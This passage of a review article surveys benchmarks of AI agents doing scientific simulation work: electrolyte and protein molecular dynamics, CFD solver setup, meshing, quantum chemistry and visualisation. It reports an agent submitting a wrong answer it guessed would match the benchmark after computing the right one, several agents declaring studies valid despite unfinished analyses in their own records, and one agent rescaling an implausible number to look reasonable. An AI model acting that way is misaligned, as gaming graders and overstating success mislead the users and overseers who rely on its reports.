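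GLM-5.3-Flash failed another task after calculating the correct answer. It had to measure how far a small molecule drifts relative to a protein in a simulation. An atom that leaves one side of the simulation box re-enters on the opposite side, so a protein can appear torn in two. The agent noticed gaps of more than 14 nanometres between neighbouring parts of the protein, repaired them, and correctly calculated a drift of at most 0.23 nanometres. Then it guessed that the benchmark's reference answer had been calculated without this repair, and submitted its uncorrected result of up to 2.27 nanometres. A score of 0 is fair because the submitted result was wrong, but the agent was trying to match the benchmark and might have given a real user the right number.

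### Valid simulations, incomplete studies

ElectrolyteMD-Bench sets a single, much longer task. Agents must simulate three liquid electrolytes for lithium batteries, each with about 50,000 atoms, and compare how the ions are arranged and how they move. Wu and colleagues supplied the compositions and the formulas for the forces. The agents built the systems, chose how long to simulate each liquid within a budget of 100 nanoseconds of simulated time, analysed the results, wrote a report and decided when to stop.

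The team tested eight combinations of a base model and a coding agent. All 24 simulations, three per combination, were valid, but every analysis had at least one fault, so none of the eight studies met all the scientific requirements.

| Main fault in the analysis | Base model and coding agent |
|---|---|
| Too little data for the transport properties | GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex |
| Required analyses missing | GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 with OpenCode |
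| A different quantity in place of the required one | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Codex, GLM-5.2 with OpenCode |
| Numerical error | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Codex |
| Wrong physical definition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenCode |

The wrong definition concerned the transference number, the share of the electric current that lithium ions carry. For a salt whose ions each have a single charge, it is

t = (L₊₊ − L₊₋) / (L₊₊ − 2L₊₋ + L₋₋),

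where the three L values describe how the movements of lithium ions and negative ions are correlated, within each group and between the two. The minus signs allow for the opposite charges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already multiplied the L values by the charges, which reverses the sign of L₊₋, and then used a formula meant for the unmultiplied values. With invented values of L₊₊ = 2, L₊₋ = 1 and L₋₋ = 4, the right answer is 0.25, but this mistake gives 0.375. The agent reported that two of its three results needed more data and that the third had converged. More data would only have given it the wrong number more precisely.

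DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored the volume of the box in a number format that cannot hold extremely small values, so multiplying the volume in cubic metres by Boltzmann's constant gave zero. Dividing by that zero produced infinite or undefined conductivities in the calculations that would have shown whether the conductivity was stable over time.

The agents' claims that their studies were valid were no more reliable than their analyses. At least four of the eight declared their study valid, including MiniMax-M3, which listed four kinds of required analysis as unfinished in the same record. Wu and colleagues ran the best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, three times. The runs agreed on how the ions are arranged, but two differed by a factor of 11.6 in how fast lithium moves through one of the liquids. The runs kept only 5, 2 and 20 nanoseconds of simulation for analysis, and all three declared the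 study valid although required transport analyses were unresolved. In the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol had correctly identified the lack of data, so its false claim of success in the repeat runs was not simply due to ignorance.

The result of zero out of eight overstates how badly the agents did. A study had to pass all 21 items to count as complete, and by the published ratings GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 81 points out of 100. Wu and colleagues also settled some detailed criteria after seeing the agents' files, which makes it easier to find fault, although experts reviewed the decisions. If all eight combinations had the same chance of success, eight failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. The overclaiming is stronger evidence because it contradicts the agents' own records and does not depend on the pass mark.

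### Good answers that score zero

A patent records one way to make a molecule, and chemists can usually think of others. In Crucible, the two DeepSeek models lost more points for valid routes that differed from the patent than for unusable routes. In one task that GLM-5.3-Flash passed, its first three routes differed only in the reagent that supplied one carbon atom, and only the third matched the patent. Without that route, the agent would have scored 0 with nearly the same chemistry. The low scores for synthesis routes are therefore a poor measure of how many of the routes would work in a laboratory. However, requiring a match prevents the benchmark from rewarding a route merely because software rates it as plausible.

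The reference answers also contain mistakes. Many tasks come from the Open Reaction Database, whose records a program extracted from patents. The program labelled palladium, a catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. Liu and colleagues removed 52,940 reactions with conflicting conditions, but some doubtful references remain. One procedure includes filtering, washing and drying a solid, but its reference protocol leaves out the drying, so an agent that included it lost points. Another procedure specifies heating a mixture at 200 °C for half an hour and then at 160 °C for 42 hours, but the reference lists only 200 °C, so an agent that answered 160 °C got no credit for the conditions.

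Crucible also scores each task separately. An agent never has to plan the synthesis of a molecule it designed in another task, so a bad design cannot affect later tasks. Multiplying the stage scores would not give the success rate of a whole project, because a project could use any working route, even one that differs from the patent. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats tests of components, workflows, research tasks and complete discovery cycles as different kinds of evaluation.

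AutoMat, a benchmark from CLSP, a language-processing centre at Johns Hopkins University, comes closer to a whole project. Agents try to reproduce 85 claims from published papers in computational materials science, sometimes with only the paper's text. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded about 54% of the time and Codex with GPT-5.4 about 24%. Another AI agent scores the attempts, and AutoMat's developers calibrated its scoring against expert judgments. The claims come from only ten papers, and at least 31 come from a single paper, according to *CompMat-Bench*, so how well an agent handles that paper could greatly affect its overall success rate.

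## Tests of solver configuration

Scores on complete tasks seldom show which stage went wrong, but tests of a single stage can. Researchers have applied agents most often to solver configuration. Yue and colleagues criticized earlier CFD agents for focusing narrowly on this stage.

Solver configuration can be narrow because an agent supports only a few programs and types of case, or because the physics of the problem allows only a small range of values, even when the agent has every option available.

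Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, list seven specialised simulation agents, each tied to a single program, which for four of them is OpenFOAM. The developers' own test sets range from one case to 315. General coding agents are less restricted. Shi and Zhang ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on several programs, using the same prompt template for each. It passed all 12 tasks in FEniCS, a free program for solving physical equations on a mesh, but only five of 15 in COMSOL, a commercial package. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because FEniCS runs only had to converge, while COMSOL answers had to be within 10% of a reference.

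The time step is a good example of a setting with a narrow range. Engineers often check it with the Courant number,

Co = UΔt / Δx,

where U is the flow speed, Δt the time step and Δx the width of a cell. It is the number of cells that the fluid crosses in one step, and many solvers become unstable when it is much above 1. For air moving at 10 metres per second through cells one millimetre wide, the limit is a step of about 0.0001 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it is 100 times shorter.

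A time step that is too long usually crashes the run, but the error message may not identify it as the cause. When EasyFoam simulated gas flow through a nozzle, three runs stopped with negative temperatures, one below −13,000 kelvin. The log showed the impossible temperature but not the setting that caused it. Yin and colleagues wrote a procedure for later cases based on this failure. The agent finds the first impossible value, checks that the boundary conditions and gas properties are consistent with one another, and then changes one setting at a time in a copy of the case.

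### Settings that the software rejects

Unsupported options are much easier to fix. For many settings, OpenFOAM looks up the requested option in a list. If the option is missing, the program stops and prints the name of the setting and the valid choices.

*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from tests at Peking University. An agent set the mixture type for a compressible flow to "perfectGas", which is a real OpenFOAM option but for the equation of state. OpenFOAM reported an unknown mixture type and listed "pureMixture" as the supported one. Replacing "perfectGas" with "pureMixture" let the run proceed.

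Xiao and colleagues tested OpenCode, a general coding agent, with MiniMax-M2.1 as its base model, on nine of FoamBench's 16 advanced cases. They judged the nine to be close variants of existing cases, although FoamBench's developers intended the advanced cases to match no tutorial. Most needed only a few edits, such as a new turbulence model or boundary condition.

With OpenCode's default prompt, the agent finished four of the nine cases. It could often use the logs to fix basic errors, but it struggled to choose settings that kept the simulation stable to the end. The researchers then wrote a new prompt that told the agent to find the most similar tutorial, copy it, change as little as possible, and use the logs to fix errors until the run reached its end time. With this prompt, the same model finished all nine cases, and seven came close to the reference solution.

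"Close" means within FoamBench's lenient limit, which allows a typical error of about 32%. The researchers ran each case only once per prompt. Five cases were finished with only one of the two prompts, and each time it was the new one. If the prompts were equally good, that would happen about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the improvement is probably real. But the new prompt combined several instructions, and the test can't show how much each contributed.

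Shi and Zhang provide some evidence on repair alone by counting how many of FoamBench's 110 basic cases Claude Code solved within a given number of calls to OpenFOAM programs. It solved 79 within two calls, usually one for the mesh and one for the solver, and 106 within ten. Not all of the additional 27 involved repairs, because some cases need a third program to set the initial values.

*IteraSim RAG* also tested whether its agent could repair two deliberately damaged simulations of flow in a cavity. One was missing a setting, and the other had a mesh file with a broken structure. The agent was told only that the run had stopped with a fatal error. In both cases, it reran the solver to get the full message, corrected the fault, and finished the simulation. Two simple cases are too few to estimate a repair rate.

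Weaker models can still get stuck at this stage. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software on a desktop computer, includes 14 OpenFOAM tasks. Each task supplies a coarse and a fine mesh, so the agent only has to configure the solver, run it, and export the results. Twelve models attempted each task once. A run passed only if the agent took no shortcuts and the exported solution had the right format, stayed unchanged when the benchmark's own solver restarted from it, and gave the right quantities of interest on both meshes.

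Of the 168 runs, 77 passed. In 26 of the 91 failures, on at least one of the two meshes, every attempt to start the solver ended in an error before the first iteration. The agents saw only screenshots from their last few steps, which makes a long error log harder for them to use than for an ordinary coding agent. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed 48 of their 56 runs, and they got the solver running on both meshes in their eight failures.

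### Settings that are legal and wrong

The software cannot reject a setting that is valid in itself but wrong for the task. Yin and colleagues give an example in which air flows through a square bend. The request specified 500 iterations, with output every 100, and EasyFoam entered both numbers correctly. But it also copied a stopping rule from the tutorial that ended the run as soon as the residuals fell below certain limits, such as 0.001 for the pressure.

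The solver stopped at iteration 145, so the outputs for iterations 200 to 500 did not exist. It nevertheless reported convergence and exited with code zero, which usually indicates success.

Yin and colleagues ran the task with two versions of the agent. The version without repair identified the stopping rule but left it in place, and its result failed because output was missing, not because the physics was wrong. The full version deleted the rule and reran the solver with the same mesh and physical conditions. This run reached iteration 500 and passed every check. The residuals were so small that the flow at iteration 145, where the rule had stopped the solver, may already have been close to its final state. An engineer who needed only the final flow might have accepted it.

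The errors in *OSWorld-Science* were often more serious. In 20 of its failed OpenFOAM runs, the agent computed a solution with a setting that contradicted the task:

| Contradictory setting | Runs |
|---|---|
| An entry that disabled part of the set-up without stopping the solver | 6 |
| The wrong approximation formula or limiter | 5 |
| The wrong numerical treatment of resistance in a porous block | 4 |
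| A wrong boundary condition | 3 |
| Tolerances left over from a tutorial | 2 |

Five of the 20 runs diverged, and the other 15 converged to a different solution from the one the task required. The researchers reran the agents' cases with corrections, and eight of the 20 passed with only one word or line changed.

Three of the six disabled set-ups were exceptions to the rule that misspelt settings are easy to repair. OpenFOAM checks the options it looks up, so a wrong one is usually obvious, but it ignores entries it never looks up. The agents had put their settings in a block called SIMPLEC, which is the name of a real algorithm but not of a block the solver reads, so the settings were ignored without an error.

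In most of the 20 runs, the agent explained the physics correctly but typed a file that didn't match its explanation. In a simulation of turbulent flow over a bump, for example, the task ruled out "linearUpwindV", one variant of a formula for estimating values between cells, but Kimi K3 typed it in the file. Kimi K3 printed the file six times in its last 24 steps and never questioned that word, although the relevant line was visible in only two of the screenshots. Replacing the word would have made the run pass.

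Agents may also fail to fix an error that has a visible symptom. *OSWorld-Science* also includes 14 tasks in Ansys Fluent, a commercial flow solver. In seven runs, a set-up error produced a physically implausible number on the screen, such as zero drag on a cylinder, and the agent did not find the cause in any of them. In one task, fluid entered a channel at 1 metre per second. GPT-5.6 Luna got a peak speed of 16.2 and divided it by ten, which made the number look reasonable but did not correct the simulation.

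### A basis set that works for most molecules

In quantum chemistry, a basis set that is adequate for one molecule can be badly wrong for another. A negative ion holds its extra electron loosely, so the electron spreads far from the nuclei. To describe it, the basis set needs diffuse functions, which extend unusually far out. A basis set without them may work well for neutral molecules, but a quantum-chemistry program will also accept it for a negative ion.

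In Liu and colleagues' benchmark Crucible, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning had to calculate the energy barrier for a reaction in which a negative ion displaces another group from a carbon atom. It chose CCSD(T), one of the most accurate standard methods, but used it with a basis set that lacked diffuse functions. All six calculations completed, and the agent reported a barrier of −14.0 kilocalories per mole.

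The minus sign alone does not prove that the result is wrong. The ion and the molecule attract each other, so the transition state can have a lower energy than the two reactants when they are far apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake with hydroxide (OH⁻) and fluoromethane (CH₃F), for which the reference barrier is also negative. Its energies, in hartrees, were:

barrier = E(transition state) − E(OH⁻) − E(CH₃F)

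= −215.23585 + 75.65767 + 139.55791 = −0.02027.

The calculated barrier is −12.7 kilocalories per mole, while the reference value is −2.7 and the benchmark allows an error of 2. The missing basis functions affect hydroxide most because its negative charge is concentrated on two atoms. In the transition state, the charge is spread over a larger structure. The calculation therefore overestimates the reactants' energy more than the transition state's, which makes the barrier too low.

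Suitable basis sets were available, and a tool had listed them before DeepSeek-V4-Pro began. The agent recognised the problem only after using up its five minutes of computing time, and it submitted the number anyway.

Comparing two methods can expose such errors. In another Crucible task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict the energy change when ethylene glycol dinitrate moves from gas into water. A fast approximate method gave −5.54 kilocalories per mole, and a slower density-functional calculation with a different model of the water gave −0.54, though both ran without errors. The agent made a rough third estimate of −5.6 from the compound's vapour pressure and solubility, and submitted −5.54. The measured value is −5.73, so an agent that automatically trusted the slower method would have failed.

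Crucible tests whether agents choose suitable settings, but not whether they can write a quantum-chemistry input file. The agents pass the method and basis set to a tool, which prepares the calculation. In the university exercises for El Agente Q, the prompts supplied the method and basis set, and the agent had to write the input file. An agent could do well on either test and still fail when it has to both choose the method and write the file.

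### What a copied tutorial hides

A tutorial gives the agent a combination of settings that already works. A high score on a close variant of the tutorial shows that the agent can find the right example and edit it, but not that it can choose working settings for an unfamiliar problem.

Shi and Zhang measured how much tutorials help by giving Claude Opus 4.6 three levels of access:

| Tasks | No tutorials | Tutorials optional | Relevant tutorial required |
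|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench, basic (110) | 89 | 102 | 106 |
| PyChrono simulations (45) | 22 | 22 | 25 |

For FoamBench's basic cases, the right tutorial contains most of the answer. The model had probably seen these public tutorials during training, which would help explain its 89 successes when it was not given them. The gain was smaller on PyChrono, a program for simulating mechanical systems. Shi and Zhang attribute this to the difficulty of building the right model of the system, which a reminder about syntax does not help with. They ran each configuration only once, so the three-task difference on PyChrono could be due to chance.

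Copying can also introduce errors. Shi and Zhang list "over-trusting the tutorial" among the ways their agents failed, meaning that an agent kept every tutorial setting and missed a condition implied by the request. The stopping rule in the bend simulation is the same kind of mistake. In *OSWorld-Science*, where the tasks specify many of the settings, agents consulted the tutorial folder in 46% of successful runs and 52% of failed ones. This comparison excludes one task that agents could solve with their own code. Agents may have turned to the tutorials when they were already in trouble, so the comparison does not show that tutorials were useless.

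When Xiao and colleagues tried their method on high-speed combustion, the solver often crashed or diverged, and repairs based on the logs did not reliably produce a stable set-up. Burning heats the gas, which changes its density and speed, and these changes in turn affect the burning. The log may therefore show where the numbers became impossible but not which of several connected settings to change. They called these attempts preliminary and did not say how many they made, so there is no failure rate to compare with the nine successes.

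Agents can simulate some other flames. *Foam-Agent* (2025) reports that its agent accurately reproduced the sharp boundaries of a methane flame between two opposing streams of gas, but the case was a variant of an OpenFOAM tutorial. The Peking University group's agent, FlamePilot, also reads scientific papers. In *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked it to reproduce a published simulation of fuel burning in hot gas with little oxygen. FlamePilot extracted the settings from the paper and produced a working case, but its first results differed significantly from experimental measurements.

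The agent then proposed changes based on other papers. A researcher chose which to try, including a new value for a constant in the turbulence model, and refined the mesh by hand. FlamePilot ran the revised simulations, and the results agreed much better with the experiment. The whole process took a few hours. This is good evidence that an agent can save a combustion researcher time on a problem beyond the standard tutorials, but weaker evidence that the agent could configure such a case alone, because the researcher made the key decisions and both researcher and agent had the measurements to guide them.

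## Tests of geometry and mesh preparation

In most of the flow tests of solver configuration, the mesh came from a tutorial or was supplied with the task. Without a ready-made mesh, the agent has to build both the shape and the mesh. According to *Dmsh* (2026), which introduces an automatic meshing program, an experienced engineer can spend days meshing one complex shape.

### From a description to cells

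One of FoamBench's advanced tasks is to simulate the flow past two squares in a channel. In the version that Xiao and colleagues used, the channel is 5 units long and 2.5 high. The squares have sides of 1 unit and sit at mid-height, with their centres 1.5 and 3.5 units from the inlet. The agent must first convert this description into coordinates. The first square, for example, spans 1 to 2 along the channel and 0.75 to 1.75 in height.

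The task requires blockMesh, OpenFOAM's basic meshing program, which fills the region with six-sided blocks and divides each block into cells. The agent has to list the corners of every block, and an obstacle is a place with no block. Extending the sides of both squares across the channel divides it into 15 rectangles, in five columns and three rows. The agent must define the 13 rectangles outside the squares as blocks and number 48 corners correctly (24 on the front face and 24 on the back).

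*AeroZoo* (2026), a collection of aerodynamic test problems, builds the thin cells needed next to a wall in layers, each 1.5 times as thick as the one below. It estimates the thickness of the first layer from formulas for a flat plate, because that thickness had to be chosen before the flow was known.

The agent then groups the outer faces of the mesh under the names used in the boundary conditions, such as "inlet" and "wall". Finally, it should check the cells, because very stretched or slanted ones make the solver inaccurate or unstable. *AeroZoo* accepts a mesh only if one connected region holds at least 99.9% of the cells, every required boundary exists, and the cells are within fixed quality limits.

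### Why a bad mesh can still run

A solver works with cells and boundary names and has no access to the original request. If an agent defines all 15 rectangles as blocks and names no surfaces for the squares, it produces a mesh of an empty channel. The cells still pass the quality check, and the simulation can converge. Xiao and colleagues count a missing obstacle among the errors hardest for agents to fix, because it may not cause an error message.

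A mesh of the right shape can also be too coarse. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026) calculated the stress in a plate with a round hole. Pulling on the plate with a stress of 100 megapascals should produce a peak of 300 megapascals at the edge of the hole. A mesh of 164 cells gave 188, and one of about 6,000 gave 300. Both calculations finished, but the coarser mesh underestimated the peak stress by 37%. Adding smaller cells around the hole by a fixed rule reduced the error only to 23%.

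### Flat obstacles

Somasekharan and colleagues cite the two squares as an example of poor spatial reasoning. The request gave the size and position of both, but Foam-Agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, built the wrong shape. The result comes from one task and a 2024 model. It also doesn't show whether the model made its mistake in working out where the squares were or in converting correct positions into a list of blocks.

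A comparison by Yue and colleagues suggests that the list of blocks was at least part of the problem. They had Foam-Agent mesh a cylinder and the two squares, first with OpenFOAM's own tools and then with Gmsh, a free meshing program. With Gmsh, the agent writes a short Python script describing the channel and the obstacles, and Gmsh works out the individual cells. The OpenFOAM meshes left out the obstacles, but the simulations still ran and produced pictures of the wrong flow. The Gmsh meshes included the obstacles. Yue and colleagues used these two examples to show why their agent needed Gmsh, so the comparison doesn't measure how often Gmsh helps.

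Foam-Agent can also work from finished meshes. When Yue and colleagues supplied these for two arrangements of wings, the agent's results closely matched an expert's.

Xiao and colleagues tested newer models on four of FoamBench's seven flat obstacle tasks, running each once per set-up. With MiniMax-M2.1 as the base model, their coding agent produced one usable mesh:

| Obstacle | Mesh made with MiniMax-M2.1 |
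|---|---|
| Off-centre cylinder | Copied from a tutorial, with the cylinder in the wrong place |
| Diamond | Obstacle missing |
| Two squares | Obstacles missing |
| Rectangle | Usable |

Even for the usable mesh, the agent did not follow the instruction to use only blockMesh. It used snappyHexMesh, an OpenFOAM program that carves a shape out of a background grid.

With GPT-5.2, the agent completed all four simulations, both with its standard prompt and with one that told it to start from a tutorial. In another test on the diamond, it made one mesh with blockMesh and one with Gmsh, each in a single pass. The most refined mesh, which combined regular outer blocks with small irregular cells around the diamond, needed several rounds of human guidance.

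Xiao and colleagues concluded that an agent's meshing ability depends largely on its base model. That is plausible, but four tasks are weak evidence. The two models differed on three of them, and if they were equally good, all three differences would favour GPT-5.2 one time in eight (0.5³). As with ChemCrow's four syntheses, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. The researchers also judged the GPT-5.2 flows by whether they looked physically plausible, and did not report how far they deviated from the reference solutions.

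All four shapes are simple outlines in a mesh one cell thick. They have no curved surfaces that meet at an angle, no thin walls and no narrow gaps in three dimensions, all of which are common in real parts. According to *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026), thin gaps and sharply curved regions force car engineers to retry a mesh several times.

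### Custom shapes with automatic checks

Upadhyay and Reinhart limited the language model to turning the request into a structured list of settings and, if the shape is not in a built-in catalogue, writing a Gmsh script for it. Human-written code does the rest. Before meshing, the software checks that the shape has a positive volume, that every required boundary name exists, and that each named surface has a positive area. If a check fails, the model receives the error and can try again, up to three attempts in total.

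Nine of ten custom shapes passed and meshed at the first attempt. The tenth, an obround slot (a slot with rounded ends), failed all three times. Retrying therefore rescued none of the failures, but there was only one to rescue, so the test says almost nothing about how well retries work. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. Upadhyay and Reinhart themselves warn that the result is no evidence of reliability on arbitrary CAD-like parts. (CAD, or computer-aided design, is the software in which engineers draw parts.)

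In a separate audit of 15 saved cases, 14 reached the meshing stage, and all 14 kept every required boundary name when the software converted the mesh for the solver. However, the checks do not test whether the shape matches the request, so a bracket with its bolt hole in the wrong place could pass them all.

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) used a second agent to look for such errors. Starting from a photograph of an L-shaped steel bracket, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 built a mesh with 171,504 nodes (roughly, the corner points of the cells) and ran seven stress analyses. The whole job took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

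The reviewing agent makes its own count of the features in the photograph instead of relying on the first agent's count. It checks that the arms of the bracket share nodes where they meet, and then follows the inner and outer outlines through the mesh to look for steps, gaps or reversals. A further check repeats the main calculation on a coarser mesh to see whether the answer changes too much. If the mesh fails, the reviewing agent sends it back with instructions for correcting it, up to five times.

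A reviewer of this kind could have caught the missing squares, which Foam-Agent's reviewer could not detect by reading error messages. But both of Wilke's agents use the same language model with different instructions, so they may misread a photograph in the same way. A photograph also cannot give the exact dimensions. Wilke measured the real bracket only after the agents had finished, then published the differences. Wilke holds that an engineer must sign off on any such analysis. The test used a single bracket, so it can't show how often the reviewer catches mistakes.

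### Simulating without a fitted mesh

*MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) avoided the hardest part of meshing. Its agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, received a few words such as "a park bench" and decided how people use the object, its size and material, and where to place supports and loads. Separate generative models usually produced the shape. The agent completed a stress calculation for each of 50 objects, which took an average of 6.5 minutes and cost an average of $1.30 per object.

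Generated surfaces often cross themselves or include loose pieces, and conventional meshing programs reject many of them because the cells have to follow the surface. MechFoundry instead covers the object with a grid of cubes, smaller near the surface, that need not line up with it. For each corner of the grid, the software calculates the distance s to the surface, with a minus sign for points inside the object. It converts this distance into

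φ = ½(1 − tanh(s/ε)),

where ε is half the width of the smallest cube. The value of φ is almost 1 inside the object, 0.5 on the surface, and almost 0 outside. The solver weights the material by φ, so a cube that the surface cuts through counts only in part. Supports and loads act through the same blurred layer.

This makes the method tolerant of bad surfaces but limits the detail it can capture. By default, the smallest cubes are 1.5% as wide as the object's longest side, or 15 millimetres for a bench one metre long. The grid cannot accurately represent a sheet thinner than that, and it does not precisely capture how bars only a few cubes thick bend.

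Luo and colleagues measured the error by solving the same problems on three conventional meshes per object that follow the surface. The comparison covers 47 objects because the conventional program rejected three surfaces that crossed themselves.

| Difference from the fitted meshes | Default grid | One level finer |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement, median | 4.6–6.6% | 2.7–3.0% |
| Displacement and its gradients combined, median | 16–19% | 8.1–8.4% |
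| Objects more than 10% off in displacement on at least one mesh | 14 of 47 | 10 of 47 |

For a typical object, the method's prediction of how far each point moves is within a few percent of the conventional result. The gradients of the displacement, which determine the stress and therefore whether a part breaks, are less accurate. Most of the large differences occurred in objects with thin walls, narrow gaps or small supports. The conventional results are also inexact, because the simple four-sided cells in their meshes tend to be too stiff in bending.

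Both methods used the same shape, supports and loads, so their agreement does not show that the agent set up the right problem. Luo and colleagues had two panels of language models grade the setup. Both panels rated the geometry highly for only 15 of the 50 objects, but the panels' grades agreed poorly, and no human experts checked the grades.

MechFoundry uses ordinary code to build the mesh, which shows that developers can work around a language model's weakness at meshing without improving the model. Similarly, in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), the agent edits a CAD model of about 1,650 values, and a fixed program turns each version into a simulation. Neither result is evidence that a language model can make a good mesh.

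### Real CAD parts

The improvement from MiniMax-M2.1 to GPT-5.2 supports the view that this weakness is disappearing as models get stronger, but tests of a newer model suggest that it remains for complex parts. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra design tasks from engineering practice and checked whether the results were valid solids.

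| Task | Cases with valid solids |
|---|---|
| Build parts from a written description | 11 of 12 |
| Build parts from engineering drawings | 6 of 8 |
| Rebuild an existing part as an editable model | 6 of 11 |

The three most complex parts in the last group all failed. The model had particular trouble with thin walls and intersecting cavities, where it produced surfaces that crossed themselves. Checking its own work did not reliably help, because its corrections sometimes introduced new errors. A valid solid could also have the wrong shape. When the model worked from pictures, each solid was valid, but it sometimes built one part as several overlapping solids.

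These tests stopped before meshing, so they do not show how many of the parts a meshing program would have accepted. Self-intersection is a serious defect for meshing. The conventional program rejected three of MechFoundry's surfaces because of it, and *AeroZoo* does not allow it in any shape it meshes.

Files from manufacturers pose other problems. *Unstructured Mesh Tools for Fusion Energy System Design* (2026) describes CAD models with many parts that are irrelevant to the simulation, small overlaps and gaps between components, and extremely narrow "sliver" faces, all of which have to be removed before meshing. Many agents never encounter these problems. *AutoFOAM* (2026), for example, generates its shapes from 13 adjustable Gmsh templates.

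A Peking University project came closer to industrial work. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to help develop a meshing procedure for fuel injectors, starting from files that describe each surface as a set of triangles. Engineers checked the first three designs, including the mesh and the boundary names. The agent then turned the procedure into scripts, which processed another 137 designs. This is strong evidence that an agent can help build a meshing procedure that works on many related shapes, but not that it could do so unsupervised. The team kept engineers closely involved because a completed run can still use the wrong geometry.

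Failures at this stage also depend heavily on the mesh settings. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for better wing designs, retested 1,913 wing shapes that had failed at meshing. The original meshing script accepted only one with its default settings, but 605 with a different number of cell layers. An agent that treats every meshing failure as a bad shape could therefore discard many usable designs, although the retest checked only whether the program accepted the mesh, not whether a simulation on it would converge.

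The largest reported improvement on complicated shapes comes from a company's test of its own product. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that their system raised the share of simulations that converged on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1% to 74%, in 100 cases with one attempt each. The language model contributed little to this improvement, because it translates the user's request and helps people review the evidence, while specialised models propose the settings and fixed rules check them. About a quarter of the cases still failed, and a simulation that converges can still give the wrong lift or drag.

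## Tests of visualisation and reported numbers

Engineers can't read the raw output of a flow simulation, so they need it turned into a picture or a few numbers. Even when the simulation is sound, an agent can get the picture or the numbers wrong.

### From solver output to a picture or a number

To draw a flow, an agent first decides which part of the data to show. A slice is a flat cut through the region, coloured by a quantity such as speed. A contour joins all points with the same value, and in three dimensions it becomes a surface called an isosurface. Streamlines follow the flow from chosen starting points, so if those points are badly placed, the streamlines can miss the eddies behind a building.

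The agent then chooses a colour scale and a camera position. If the speeds run from 0 to 10 metres per second but the scale runs from 0 to 100, the whole flow appears in nearly the same colour. A camera on the wrong side may not show the part the engineer cares about. The software doesn't report an error for any of these choices.

To report a number, the agent has to sample the flow at the right places and average over the right period. The first part of a run still reflects the guessed starting values. Suppose the average wind speed in six successive minutes is 3.0, 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.0 metres per second. Averaging all six gives 3.75, which is 6% below the settled value. One task in UrbanWind-AgentBench, the benchmark of Qu and colleagues, gives the agent data from 64 measuring points, called probes, over six one-minute windows. The agent must find the earliest time to start averaging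 at which the wind speed drifts by at most 5% and the energy of the turbulence by at most 2%.

The order of the calculation matters too. If the wind at a street corner blows at 2 metres per second from the left half the time and from the right the other half, its average velocity is zero but its average speed is 2 metres per second. An agent that averages the velocity before calculating the speed would report an average speed of zero.

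Others can recompute such a number only if the agent provides the raw samples and records which run produced them, which probes and time window it used, and how it did the calculation.

### SciVisAgentBench

Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SciVisAgentBench*, collected 108 tasks in five suites:

- 48 tasks in ParaView, such as drawing isosurfaces, streamlines and charts
- 13 tasks on drawing and measuring molecules
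- 11 tasks on biological images
- 9 tasks on topology, such as finding the points where a field peaks or changes character
- 27 tasks in which the agent must draw an unlabelled three-dimensional scan and identify the object

In one ParaView task, the agent loads the velocities of a turbulent flow and starts streamlines from 50 points along a line. It must colour them by speed, draw them as tubes of a given thickness, add a colour bar, and use a given camera position. The instructions are detailed because Ai and colleagues wanted each task to have one right picture, and they dropped or tightened tasks that allowed several good ones. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can produce a specified view, but hardly whether it can choose an informative one.

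A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the agent's picture with an expert's and gives up to 10 points for each of several written goals. For the streamlines, the goals are the overall match, the flow pattern, the coverage and the colours. Claude Code scored 35 out of 40 and Codex scored 24. ParaView-MCP, a specialised agent that calls ready-made ParaView functions, scored 8, and ChatVis, which writes ParaView scripts, scored 0.

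Programs award the remaining points for things such as saving the right files, answering a multiple-choice question correctly, or using little time and text. Where the camera and lighting are fixed, the researchers also calculate how similar the two pictures are. They also tried comparing the agents' scripts with a reference script, but stopped because correct and incorrect scripts often looked equally similar to it.

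The agents attempted each task three times. These are the results for the ParaView suite:

| Agent and base model | Average score | Completed | Passed on a single run | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6 | 98% | 74% | 92% | 50% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 95% | 77% | 94% | 52% |
| ChatVis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.4 | 54% | 46% | 56% | 31% |
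| ChatVis, GPT-5.2 | 30.8 | 44% | 38% | 60% | 17% |
| ParaView-MCP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 53% | 26% | 42% | 15% |
| ParaView-MCP, GPT-5.2 | 24.6 | 47% | 24% | 29% | 19% |

Ai and colleagues describe a pass as producing a valid output, such as a picture that is not empty and is in the expected place. This is a weak requirement, so Codex's 77% pass rate is not the share of its pictures an expert would accept.

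### Tasks that always pass and tasks that never do

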